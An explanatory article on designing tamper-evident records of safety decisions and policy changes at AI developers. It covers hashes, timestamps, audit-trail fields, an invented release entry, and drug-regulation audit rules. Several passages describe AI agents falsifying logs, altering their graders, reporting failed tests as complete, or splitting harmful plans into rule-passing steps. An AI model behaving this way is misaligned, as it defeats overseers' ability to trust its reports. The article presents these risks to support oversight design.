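# Tamper-evident records of safety decisions and policy changes at AI developers

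## What a tamper-evident record is and what it must guard against

A tamper-evident record is built so that someone else can detect a later change to it. The person who keeps it may still be able to alter or destroy it, but cannot pass off an altered version as the original to anyone who checks. Laboratories have long kept such records in bound paper notebooks with numbered pages. Since about 1990, computer scientists have worked on making digital files tamper-evident too.

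AI developers make internal decisions that deserve a tamper-evident record. Their staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, determine whether it has reached a level of concern, approve or delay its release, and sometimes grant a waiver, which is a recorded permission to depart from a rule in a stated case. Developers also publish safety frameworks, system cards and usage policies, which they can replace on their websites at any time. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A system card is the report on safety tests released with a model, and a usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model.

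To check whether a release followed the rules, a reviewer needs a record of the decision and the exact text of the framework in force that day. A company that can quietly rewrite either one can make almost any decision look compliant.

### From a test to a release decision

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most describe a similar process. The company starts with a threat model, which is a plausible route from the model to severe harm, such as a novice building a biological weapon with the model's help. From this it derives a threshold, the capability or risk level that triggers a stated safeguard or decision. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain thresholds.

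Staff then test the model, typically before release and often during training and after release too. They try to draw out everything the model can do, because a less thorough test would understate the danger. Next they compare the results with the threshold to determine whether the model has reached it. If it has, the company adds safeguards against misuse and tighter security against theft of the model. Finally, the people in charge decide whether those measures are enough, and they release the model, restrict it or hold it back. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. At its "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

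Deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold is largely a matter of judgment. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds to allow flexibility. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Test scores alone can't settle that question. Someone has to interpret them and decide, and a record containing only the scores would omit that decision, which is the most important step.

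The wording of the policy matters just as much. If someone changed "2021" in that threshold to a later year, the model would be compared with better tools and its added help would look smaller. A model that had reached the threshold might then fall below it, even though no test result had changed. Similarly, at a company such as xAI, which relies more on numerical thresholds, changing the number after a test can change the outcome. The exact wording also has legal consequences, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

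### Logs, audit trails and version histories

Most developers already produce plenty of records, but they keep them in many separate places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was running, who had approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. The answers are spread across experiment trackers, configuration files, software deployment logs and email threads. A system card would not help much, because it describes a model at one moment, usually its release.

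Several terms for records overlap in ordinary use, and the simplest is a **log**. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an audit log in its glossary as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed a system and what operations took place. Such a log can be complete but still easy to falsify.

An **audit trail** is a time-ordered record of who created, changed or deleted what, and it keeps the earlier values. Drug regulation has a well-developed version. The Association of Clinical Research Professionals' glossary entry *Audit Trail* reproduces the definition from ICH E6(R3), the international guideline for clinical trials, which says the trail should show the initial entry and every change, by whom, when and, where applicable, why. A second definition in the entry adds that a change must not obliterate the original. Ojewale and colleagues apply the idea to AI by putting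 approvals and waivers in the same sequence as training runs and test results. They also include tamper evidence in their definition, but it is safer to treat tamper evidence as a separate property because many systems with an "audit trail" feature let an administrator edit the trail.

A **version history** is the series of saved states of one document or one body of code. Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes, produces one. A version history makes it easy to see what changed between two dates, but it is a poor record of who authorised the change or why. Someone with sufficient rights can also rewrite the history and overwrite the shared copy.

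A **tamper-proof** record would be one that nobody can alter, but for digital records the term is mostly advertising. Crosby and Wallach (2009) argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that it is impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying or altering records in its own custody. A designer can aim instead for a **tamper-evident** record, in which alteration or destruction can be detected. Recovering destroyed records also requires copies kept elsewhere.

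### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Digital tamper-evident records have to replace the protections of a paper notebook. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes an inventor who makes daily entries in a notebook with sewn-in, numbered pages and leaves none blank. A notary or a manager signs it from time to time. Tampering is hard to hide because a torn page or an inserted line leaves physical marks, and because a second person has seen the book. Anyone can change a digital file without leaving a mark on the disk, and can easily change the date that a computer displays for it.

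A **hash** is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "Sally bought some oranges." begins c7d5d423, according to a teaching page from the University of Rhode Island. If an exclamation mark replaces the full stop, the hash begins 54adc935, and the rest of it is different too. So if somebody changes 91 to 97 in the sentence "The model refused 91 of 100 requests" in a test report, the report's hash will no longer match the one taken earlier.

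Two files with the same SHA-256 hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody can find such a pair in practice. A search would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. The whole Bitcoin network in 2015, which calculated about 300 quadrillion hashes a second, would have needed roughly 36 trillion years.

A hash stored next to the file protects against little more than accidental changes, because whoever edits the file can calculate a new hash and replace the old one. Comparing hashes reveals deliberate tampering only if the earlier hash is stored where the editor cannot change it.

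A **digital signature** ties a file to the holder of a private key, which is a secret number. The signer publishes a matching public key. The signer's computer produces the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If the file changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but not who used it or when. A head of safety could type last month's date into an approval and sign it today, and the signature would still be valid.

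A **trusted timestamp** shows that a document existed by a certain date. In the basic scheme that Haber and Stornetta describe, the author sends only the document's hash to an outside service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service doesn't need to keep a copy of anything, and it never sees the document, which matters when the document is a confidential report on how a model helps with weapons. Anyone who later doubts the date can hash the document again and compare the result with the signed hash.

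A timestamp shows that a file existed by a given time, but the file may be much older. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat timestamps in general as evidence against backdating only. If stamping is part of creating an entry, as when software obtains a stamp the moment someone saves it, the stamp also shows that the entry is no older. A dishonest timestamping service could still sign a false time. To guard against this, Haber and Stornetta propose either linking each stamp to the ones before it, so that a false one would not fit the sequence, or spreading the signing among many parties. Tamper-evident logs protect whole sequences of entries in a related way, with structures called hash chains and Merkle trees.

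### Six ways a record fails

A record of safety decisions can mislead its readers if someone changes it after the fact. It can also mislead them through problems that arise before the record is made or outside it, and cryptography is much less useful against these.

| Failure | Example at an AI developer | Who is best placed to do it | Can tamper evidence expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | A threshold in the safety framework changes, and the date on the page does not | Management for published documents; an employee or AI agent for test results | Yes, if someone else holds the earlier hash or a copy |
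| Deletion | A failed test run disappears from the log | An intruder, an administrator, or an AI agent clearing files | Yes, but the content is lost unless a copy exists |
| Backdating | Someone writes an approval after the release and dates it before | An employee or manager who skipped a step | Yes, if each entry needs an outside timestamp |
| Omission | A manager grants a waiver by word of mouth and nobody enters it | Management, an employee, or an AI agent acting outside the logged tools | No, though other entries may reveal a gap |
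| Different versions for different readers | The auditor's copy of the log contains a waiver and the board's copy does not | Whoever runs the log, or an intruder who controls it | Only if the readers compare what they have |
| False entry | An evaluator reports a test that nobody ran | Anyone who can write to the log | No |

Even working timestamps cannot always show whether a document was backdated. Suppose an approval is dated 1 March but timestamped 1 June. Only the company's word supports the March date, but the gap does not prove that someone invented the approval in June. If the company's own rule requires a timestamp on the day of signing, the gap is at least a breach of that rule, and the company has to explain it.

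Showing different versions of the log to different readers is harder to catch, because every hash can match and every signature can be valid in each version. Crosby and Wallach therefore require either that auditors collect the log's signed summaries from several sources and compare them, or that the keeper publish each summary where everybody sees the same one. Neither condition holds by default when an AI developer shows its log only to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

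Omission is probably the most serious gap for safety decisions, since the easiest way to keep an awkward decision out of the record is never to write it down. Hashes can't reveal an entry that was never made, but a rule about which entries must appear together can help. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a rule that an approval must come before any completed deployment. Under such a rule, a release without a recorded approval is noticeable because a public release is hard to hide. If a developer grants a waiver for a model it never releases, there is no such public event to reveal a missing entry.

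A tamper-evident log does not show whether an entry was true when it was written, so false entries have to be found by other means. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious participant can put garbage into the log; their system guarantees only that nobody can later hide or change it undetected. This still helps when an evaluator signs a statement that a test took place and the computing records show otherwise. The evaluator cannot secretly replace the statement with a vaguer one, because the original stays in the log with a date and the evaluator's key attached.

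Crosby and Wallach argue that if the keeper of a log knows nobody will check an entry, the keeper can alter it unnoticed, and the log is then not tamper-evident, whatever its design. They also have to assume at least one auditor whom the keeper cannot corrupt. Even sophisticated logging software therefore does little to expose tampering if a company never lets an outsider run the checks.

### Who might falsify a record, and who relies on it

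The right design depends on who might tamper with the record. Older work on secure logs assumed that the keeper was honest until an attacker took over the machine. The aim was to protect entries written before the break-in, since an attacker in full control can write anything afterwards. This model fits an outside intruder reasonably well. It also covers part of the risk from employees, who can usually change only some entries and whom the company itself wants to catch.

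Crosby and Wallach treat the keeper of a log as untrusted from the start and require it to prove its honesty to others repeatedly. A developer that logs its own safety decisions should be treated the same way. Its senior managers can direct the staff who run the log, and through them control its keys and backups. They may also have reasons to mislead from the first entry onward, such as a launch date, a competitor or a lawsuit. An honest developer benefits too, because otherwise it could not show outsiders that it has not falsified its records.

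AI agents with write access are a newer problem. These models carry out tasks on the company's systems by themselves, and one might delete a log while tidying a directory, report a failed test as complete, or alter a result to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The risk is not remote, because developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, so the model that writes an entry may be closely related to the model being tested. Agents also make it harder to tell who acted. They need their own keys, because if an agent uses an employee's login and key, the log will show a valid signature from a person who may never have seen the entry.

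Different readers need different things from the record. Staff need to know which rule applied and who approved what, and an engineer who objected to a release has a personal interest in making sure nobody can erase the objection. A board of directors wants to know whether management followed the company's published framework. Auditors and regulators have to reconstruct the order of events without relying on participants' memories, and a court will also ask whether the document before it is the one that existed at the time. But Ojewale and colleagues warn that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes. If an approval follows a test by ten minutes, the approver may have read the results quickly or not read them at all.

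The public is in the weakest position because outsiders normally see the framework, the system card and the usage policy, but none of the decisions behind them. They do have one advantage over the board against a silent edit, because the company cannot change copies of these documents that they have already saved on their own computers.

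## Choosing which safety decisions to record

Hashes and timestamps protect only what someone has entered in the record. A developer must therefore decide which actions need an entry, what each entry contains and who writes it. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 is a useful starting point. They designed it for organisations that build or use language models in general, and their two worked scenarios concern a bank and a health system. The audit trail needs several additions before it suits a company that tests whether its own model could help someone build a weapon.

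### An audit trail for a model's whole life

Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to have five properties. It should cover every stage of a model's life, including handovers between organisations. Its entries should be timestamped and in order. Nobody should be able to alter an entry undetected. Authorised auditors should be able to search it in a structured format. The last property, which matters most for safety decisions, is that approvals, waivers and similar decisions get their own entries instead of staying in emails and informal documents.

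The trail starts with where the training data came from, how staff filtered it and who approved the training run. An organisation that builds on someone else's model records which version it chose, under what licence and for what purpose. During adaptation and testing, the trail links each version of the model to its data, its test results and the decision that it was ready. At deployment, it records the settings in use, who can change them and who can withdraw the model. It then covers routine checks, incidents and updates. For an incident, the trail should show when someone detected it, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided.

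Human decisions take three forms in this scheme. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver is limited to a stated time or scope. An attestation is a statement of fact, for example that testing is complete. Each includes its owner, a reason, the model or deployment it covers, and links to supporting documents.

The architecture has three layers. Emitters, small pieces of code attached to existing tools, send an entry when, say, a training run starts or an evaluation finishes. An append-only store adds each entry to the end of the trail and links it to the previous one by a hash. An auditor interface lets a reviewer check those links, pull out everything about one model, compare two releases and export a selection. Exports can also generate entries, so the company knows who looked at what.

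Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library, llm-audit-trail, to show that this is feasible. Once an engineer adds a few lines to a training script, the library records the run's settings and results. Managers can type "approve", "waive" or "attest" at a command line and answer prompts about the owner, the reason and the scope. Everything goes into one text file, and a checking function reports the first entry that doesn't match its hash. The library covers only part of the design and doesn't keep entries confidential. The researchers leave it to future field experiments to test whether such a trail changes how people behave. They also warn that a busy system can produce millions of records, that products often combine several models, and that employers could misuse logs to watch their workers.

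In the health scenario, a model drafts doctors' notes, and hospital staff later notice delayed follow-up after abnormal test results. They would be able to use the trail to find which model version and note template were active during those visits. The bank's investigation also works back from a complaint. At a frontier developer, a reviewer may have to judge a release before anyone has been harmed, by comparing the decision with the company's own rules. But the fields that Ojewale and colleagues require in every entry identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but not the policy. Their lists of event types also have no specific type for an objection, an abandoned test or a finding that a model has stayed below a threshold.

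### The decisions that need an entry

The first entry is the **test plan**. Evaluators usually can't test the dangerous act itself, so they test a substitute, such as answering laboratory questions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true for a low score to be reassuring: the evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm, a model that fails the substitute task can't do the real one, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. The plan should state and justify each of these assumptions, and specify the tests and the score that will count as reaching the threshold. Otherwise, if someone later misuses the model by an untested route, nobody will be able to tell whether the evaluators dismissed that route or never thought of it.

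Every **test run** needs an entry with the model build, the settings, the number of attempts and the result. How much a score means depends on these details. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists shortcomings it found in 2024, including evaluations that lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Its internal report on the tests had disclosed this gap, so readers could allow for it.

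A **failed or discarded run** needs an entry just as much. Evaluators may have a good reason to discard a run, such as a crash, but if they can do so without leaving a record, they can repeat a test until they get the score they want. The software should number each run at launch, so that an abandoned run with no entry leaves a gap in the sequence. If a run does go unrecorded, the company's computing bills may show hours of testing that match no entry.

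The **threshold finding** needs its own entry, separate from the score. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI concluded from recent tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. Recording this as "threshold reached" would be wrong, so the entry has to include the exact wording. Findings that a model is below a threshold need the same care, because they allow a release to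 go ahead without further safeguards.

Dissent is easy to leave out, but a company that records only approvals builds up a file of apparently unanimous decisions, which one saved email from a former employee could discredit. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the record show who challenged a decision beforehand, what they said, and whether the person in charge accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The paper points out that if a company logs a real objection after the decision, the record proves that somebody heard it but not that it could have changed anything. It also proposes keeping the challenger's name out of the public summary to protect junior staff. This is sensible, though a company may also have to accept objections from people who won't give their names even internally.

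A **safeguard sign-off** records which protections someone checked, the evidence they used, and the risk that remains. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The sign-off needs separate fields for the recommendation and leadership's decision so that readers can see when leadership overruled its advisers.

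A **waiver** should name the rule, the reason, the scope and an end date. Managers can avoid needing one by weakening the rule first. To address this, the software described in *NovaFabric* (2026), which records the work of AI agents, treats any relaxation of a rule, such as requiring fewer approvals, as a proposal that a designated checker must approve. Rulings on what a policy means also need entries, because a convenient reading of an unclear rule can have the same effect as a waiver. For example, Anthropic's 2024 review reports that its staff had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy, which was ambiguous about whether this required a policy update.

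A **release** entry links all of this to one build, one group of users and one set of conditions. A decision not to proceed also needs an entry. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. An entry for a pause should state the conditions for ending it, so that others can later check whether the company restarted too early.

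**Internal use** of a model can be risky long before its release, and outsiders may never learn that the model is in use. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start at the determination, so nobody can check whether the company met the deadline unless the record dates that determination. Developers should also record decisions to treat an incident as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An entry made in May would show who saw the traffic and why they thought it unimportant.

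Finally, a **policy edit** needs an entry with the old and new text, the reason and the approvers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The internal entry should also list the models under test at the time, so that a reviewer can see if a threshold rose while a model was close to it and ask why.

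### The fields of an entry, with an invented example

Ojewale and colleagues give every entry a number, a time, an actor, a type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, hashes and an optional signature. A safety decision also needs:

- the policy version and the exact threshold
- the time of the decision, separately from the time of the entry
- the people who recommended and approved it
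- objections and the answers to them
- conditions, waivers and their end dates
- links to the evidence, with a hash for each document
- the people who can reverse it

Each entry should name the person who approved the decision and state their role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' published frameworks, gave one framework only 25% on a governance criterion because it mentioned "senior decision-makers" without detailing which bodies were involved. A team's name is little better, because teams change. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team or assigned the work to senior staff elsewhere. Either way, a reader of an old entry signed "Preparedness team" would have to work out who was responsible that day.

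In this invented entry, Marram Labs wants to release a model called Marram 2. The lab's framework sets a biology threshold of 60% on a 200-question test about troubleshooting virology experiments. The evaluators test build 2.0.4-h, which, unlike the release build, hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would lower the score even if the model knew the answers.

| Field | Entry |
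|---|---|
| Number and type | RD-15, release decision |
| Decided | 13 March 2026, 15:10 UTC |
| Entered | 13 March 2026, 15:22 UTC, by Ada Lunn, secretary to the release review group |
| Takes effect | 17 March 2026, 10:00 UTC |
| Model | Marram 2, build 2.0.4; hash begins 9f3a61c0 |
| Policy | Safety framework version 2.3, in force since 12 January 2026; hash begins 4be702d8 |
| Threshold | Section 4.2: a score of 60% or more on the virology test |
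| Test result | 108 of 200 (54%); run TR-119, 6 March 2026, build 2.0.4-h |
| Threshold finding | TF-12, 9 March 2026: not reached |
| Decision | Release to all customers |
| Reason | Score below the threshold; safeguards signed off |
| Recommended by | Paul Dube, head of evaluations, 12 March 2026 |
| Approved by | Karin Holt, chief safety officer |
| Objection | DS-4, Mina Sato, evaluator, 10 March 2026: the true score could be above 60%, so run a second set of questions before release |
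| Answer | Overridden by Karin Holt: section 4.2 uses the measured score. Second set due by 30 April 2026 |
| Waiver | WV-7, Owen Pryce, chief executive, 12 March 2026: release may go ahead before the outside testers' final report. Expires 27 March 2026 |
| Linked evidence | Test plan TP-31 (2 March); discarded run TR-118 (5 March); full results of TR-119; safeguard sign-off SG-9 (11 March); outside testers' interim report (10 March); a hash for each |
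| Can be reversed by | Karin Holt or the duty safety lead |

Sato has a point, because if the questions are a random sample of the problems that matter, a 54% score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 61%. Holt's answer follows the framework's wording, but a reviewer may still think she should have waited, and the entry contains the information needed to argue that.

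In the discarded run, TR-118, the model scored 82 out of 200, or 41%, because a time limit cut off 37 answers. Discarding the run replaced a reassuring score with a more worrying one, which makes the decision less suspicious. A reader can see this only because the entry links to both runs.

Suppose Lunn had written only "Marram 2 passed its biology evaluation under our safety framework". If Marram Labs lowered the threshold to 50% in April, a reader in June might compare the model's 54% score with the new threshold and conclude that the company had broken its own rule. If the company had instead raised the threshold from 50% to 60% the day before release, a reader couldn't tell from the same sentence that Marram 2 had passed only because of the change.

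### How much to log, and when

Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI systems searching them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Such bulk logs are useful because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. But decisions are hard to find in them, and staff who feel watched may take sensitive conversations elsewhere. It is better to keep a small decision record that links to the bulk logs. A workable rule is to make an entry whenever someone changes what a model may do, who can use it, or how the company judges its safety. An entry is detailed enough if a competent person who wasn't there could reconstruct the decision from it and its links.

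Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record made before anyone acts on the decision. For releases, a company can enforce this with software that blocks publication of a model without the number of an approved entry. Emergencies need an exception, since nobody should delay withdrawing a dangerous model to fill in a form. In those cases, the entry can be made within a day and marked as late. When companies let staff catch up at the end of the quarter, the late entries tend to be easy to spot, because a dozen appear within an hour and some cite versions of documents that didn't exist on the claimed decision dates.

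Many decisions happen in chats and meetings, where they may go unrecorded. The simplest remedy is a rule that no safety decision takes effect until it has an entry, even if someone clearly agreed to it aloud. In a meeting, the secretary can write the entry on a shared screen and have the approver confirm it before people leave. In a chat, a command can turn a message into a draft entry, attach the thread and ask the approver to sign. Someone should also compare the entries each month with actual releases and changes in access. Without these habits, the only record of a decision may be a brief line in an engineer's deployment notes, citing an approval that the approver may not remember giving.

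### Attributing the work of AI agents

An AI agent should never write the official record of its own work. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. They propose that the system that monitors an agent should write the log instead. They also propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. Many organisations lack such a register. In a 2026 survey they cite, 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the figure as rough.

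If an agent had run TR-119, the entry should name the agent, the model and version behind it, its instructions, the employee who started it and the system that observed it. The entry should also note any close relation between that model and Marram 2. The approver would still be a person. If agents use employees' logins instead, the record will eventually show implausible activity, such as one evaluator grading 4,000 answers between 2 and 3 a.m., and nobody will be able to tell which of her other entries she made herself.

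*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes removing an agent's power to take actions with serious consequences. The agent instead requests an action, and a central service gives the request its own number and lists the evidence required. The agent then collects signed statements from independent sources. In the paper's software example, deploying code requires separate statements that the tests passed, that at least two people approved the code, and that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each statement carries the request's number and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse old evidence. The service checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule, and logs the decision with the statements attached.

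At Marram Labs, the grading system could sign the test score and Holt could sign the approval, so that the agent only carried both to the release system. The agent could not forge either one without a stolen key. But Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. Anthropic's policy also raises the possibility that AI systems could manipulate the evidence for a risk assessment once they do much of the research behind it. Evaluators should therefore rerun a sample of important tests on systems that the agents can't reach.

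## Correcting a record without hiding the original

Some entries will turn out to be wrong. An evaluator might copy a score incorrectly, or someone might discover after a release that a test's answer key had mistakes. The company has to correct the record while keeping the old value readable, because people may have made decisions based on it.

In a paper laboratory notebook, a scientist draws a single line through the mistake, writes the new value beside it and adds initials and a date, but a database can replace the old value. Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector, compares electronic records kept without a validated audit trail to records written in pencil by someone who knows there is a rubber on the other end. Drug regulators have had rules against this since the 1990s, and their inspectors have documented many ways companies break them.

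### The US rule, phrase by phrase

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to keep records of manufacturing, laboratory tests and clinical trials. Its *Part 11* (1997), formally 21 CFR Part 11, sets the conditions under which the agency accepts electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. Most of the conditions are in section 11.10, which applies to closed systems, where the people responsible for the content of the records also control who has access. An AI developer's internal decision log would normally be a closed system.

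Paragraph (e) of eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* calls for "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails". It doesn't define "secure", but a trail is hardly secure if the people whose work it records can edit it or switch it off. An evaluation team that administers its own logging server would have this problem.

"Computer-generated" means the software makes the entry whenever someone saves a change. The trail must also record these actions "independently", so the operator can't choose what goes in. A spreadsheet with a "changes" column doesn't qualify, however carefully staff fill it in.

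"Time-stamped" means the trail records the date and time of each action. These normally come from the system's own clock, so anyone who can reset the clock can backdate an entry. Part 11 does not require a trusted timestamp from an outside party.

The audit trail has to cover actions that "create, modify, or delete" records. It has to include creation because a trail that starts with the first edit can't show when the original value was entered or whether a record existed and later disappeared.

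The rule's next sentence is its most important: "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." If someone corrects a test score from 54% to 57%, a reader must still be able to find the 54%. A note reading only "score updated" would not be enough.

Finally, the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record, and FDA must be able to review and copy it. A company could easily break the retention rule by using an ordinary logging service, since many delete old logs after a few weeks or months unless the customer changes the setting. The company would still have the release decision, but nobody could tell whether it was the original version.

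The paragraph does not expressly require the trail to give a reason for each change, though newer rules do. The omission is serious for safety decisions, because the same edit to a score could be an honest correction or an attempt to get under a threshold.

### Validation, access and signatures

Section 11.10 also requires **validation**, which means testing that a system works accurately and reliably and can reveal invalid or altered records. To validate a decision log, a tester could log in as an ordinary evaluator and try to delete an entry, change the clock, sign as somebody else, and restore an old backup over newer entries. Each attempt should fail or leave a trace. The company should repeat the tests when it updates the software, since an update can reset permissions or turn off a logging function.

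The company must limit access to authorised people and check that each has the authority to sign or alter a particular record. Where appropriate, the software must also enforce the order of steps. For example, a release system could block approval until it has a test result.

Part 11 accepts a username and password as an electronic signature and does not require a cryptographic digital signature. But each signature must belong to one person, and the company can never reassign it. The company must verify that person's identity before assigning the signature, and set up the system so that nobody else could use it unless at least two people worked together.

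A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. Without that meaning, a reader can't tell whether the head of evaluations approved a release or only confirmed that she had read the report.

The signature must also stay linked to its record, so that nobody can cut it out or copy it onto another record "by ordinary means". An email that reads "Approved" above an attached report links the two only weakly, because someone can later put a different file under the report's name. A database that stores the approval with the exact version of the report is better, though an administrator with enough rights may still be able to move the approval. Part 11 mentions digital signature standards only for open systems, where the people responsible for the records don't control access.

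### Why industry objected, and what applies now

Companies and contractors began objecting soon after the rule took effect in August 1997. FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) summarises their objections. On some interpretations, the rule would restrict the use of electronic technology unnecessarily, cost far more than the agency had expected, and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. Most concerns were about validation, audit trails, retention, copying and older systems. To comply fully, a laboratory might have to replace a good instrument because its software had no audit trail.

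FDA gave way on much of this in its September 2003 guidance. It adopted a narrow reading under which Part 11 covers electronic records that the agency's other rules, which it calls **predicate rules**, require companies to keep or submit. If a company prints its records and relies on the paper, Part 11 generally doesn't apply. For records still covered, FDA said it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copying. It also exempted systems already running before the rule took effect, if they complied with the predicate rules and the company could document that they were fit for use. It continued to enforce access limits, authority checks, staff training and the rules on signatures.

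FDA expected to rewrite Part 11 afterwards. But section 11.10 was word for word the same in June 2026 as in April 2003, and FDA's website still lists the 2003 guidance as final. The audit-trail paragraph is therefore still law, although FDA has told companies that it does not intend to enforce it separately.

This concession is limited, because FDA still enforces the predicate rules. Some require dates or a sequence of events, or forbid changes that obscure earlier entries. Another, 21 CFR 211.68(b), requires drug manufacturers to control their computer systems so that only authorised staff can change production and control records. A company that lets analysts delete test results can break that rule regardless of how FDA enforces Part 11.

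For everything else, the guidance recommends that companies use a documented risk assessment to decide how much control a system needs. FDA's example of a system that needs no validation is a word processor used only to write procedures. Audit trails are especially appropriate where staff create, change or delete regulated records in their normal work. An AI developer could sensibly do the same, with strict controls on decision records, test results and policy versions, and lighter ones on drafts and slides. However, staff might then do sensitive work wherever the controls are lightest.

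### Who reads the trail

The newer rules pay much more attention than Part 11 does to whether anyone reviews the trail.

ICH E6(R3), the international guideline for clinical trials, took effect in the EU in July 2025. FDA published its own final version that September, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026). The current text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), has detailed provisions on audit trails for the more critical data. The people running a trial should make sure that nobody disables the audit trail. They should log the creation of user accounts and changes to users' roles, and record times unambiguously, for example in coordinated universal time. The audit trail must also be clear enough to review, and reviews should be planned and their extent based on the risk.

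Under a separate provision of the guideline, each correction should name the person or computer system that made it, give a justification, and be supported by source records from around the time of the original entry. The last requirement helps prevent corrections based on convenient recollections. If an evaluator wants to change a score three months after a test, she should be able to point to the model's saved answers from the day of the test.

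Under the guideline, trial staff may change the audit trail itself only in rare cases, such as when it accidentally includes a participant's personal information, and they must log and justify the change. AI developers need a similar exception. If someone pastes a model's instructions for growing a virus into an entry that hundreds of employees can read, the company should remove the passage, record who removed it and why, and keep the original where fewer people can read it.

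Under the EU's current rules for drug manufacturing, set out in the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), manufacturers need only consider, after a risk assessment, building an audit trail into each system. They should document the reason for any change or deletion and review the trail regularly. The Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a much stricter version from July to October 2025, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The consultation drew about 2,900 comments, which the drafters were still reviewing in April, Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations*. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the final text. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data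 Governance Launchpad* still described the revision as in progress, so the 2011 version continues to apply.

The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, is nonetheless the most useful of these documents for someone designing a log. The audit trail must record who made each change, their role, the time, and the old and new values. The software must prompt users for a reason when they make a change. No user may edit the trail, which is stricter than the clinical-trial guideline. Only an administrator who has no part in the regulated work may change the trail's settings or switch it off, and the trail must record either action.

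Under the PIC/S draft, a person not directly involved in the activity reviews the trail, normally before the company releases a batch of medicine, and the person who certifies the batch can see the result. According to the draft, reading every entry may not be effective, so reviewers should look for signs of trouble such as repeated activities, omissions and unauthorised deviations, and should check the reasons given for changes. They need a copy they can search and sort, rather than a locked PDF.

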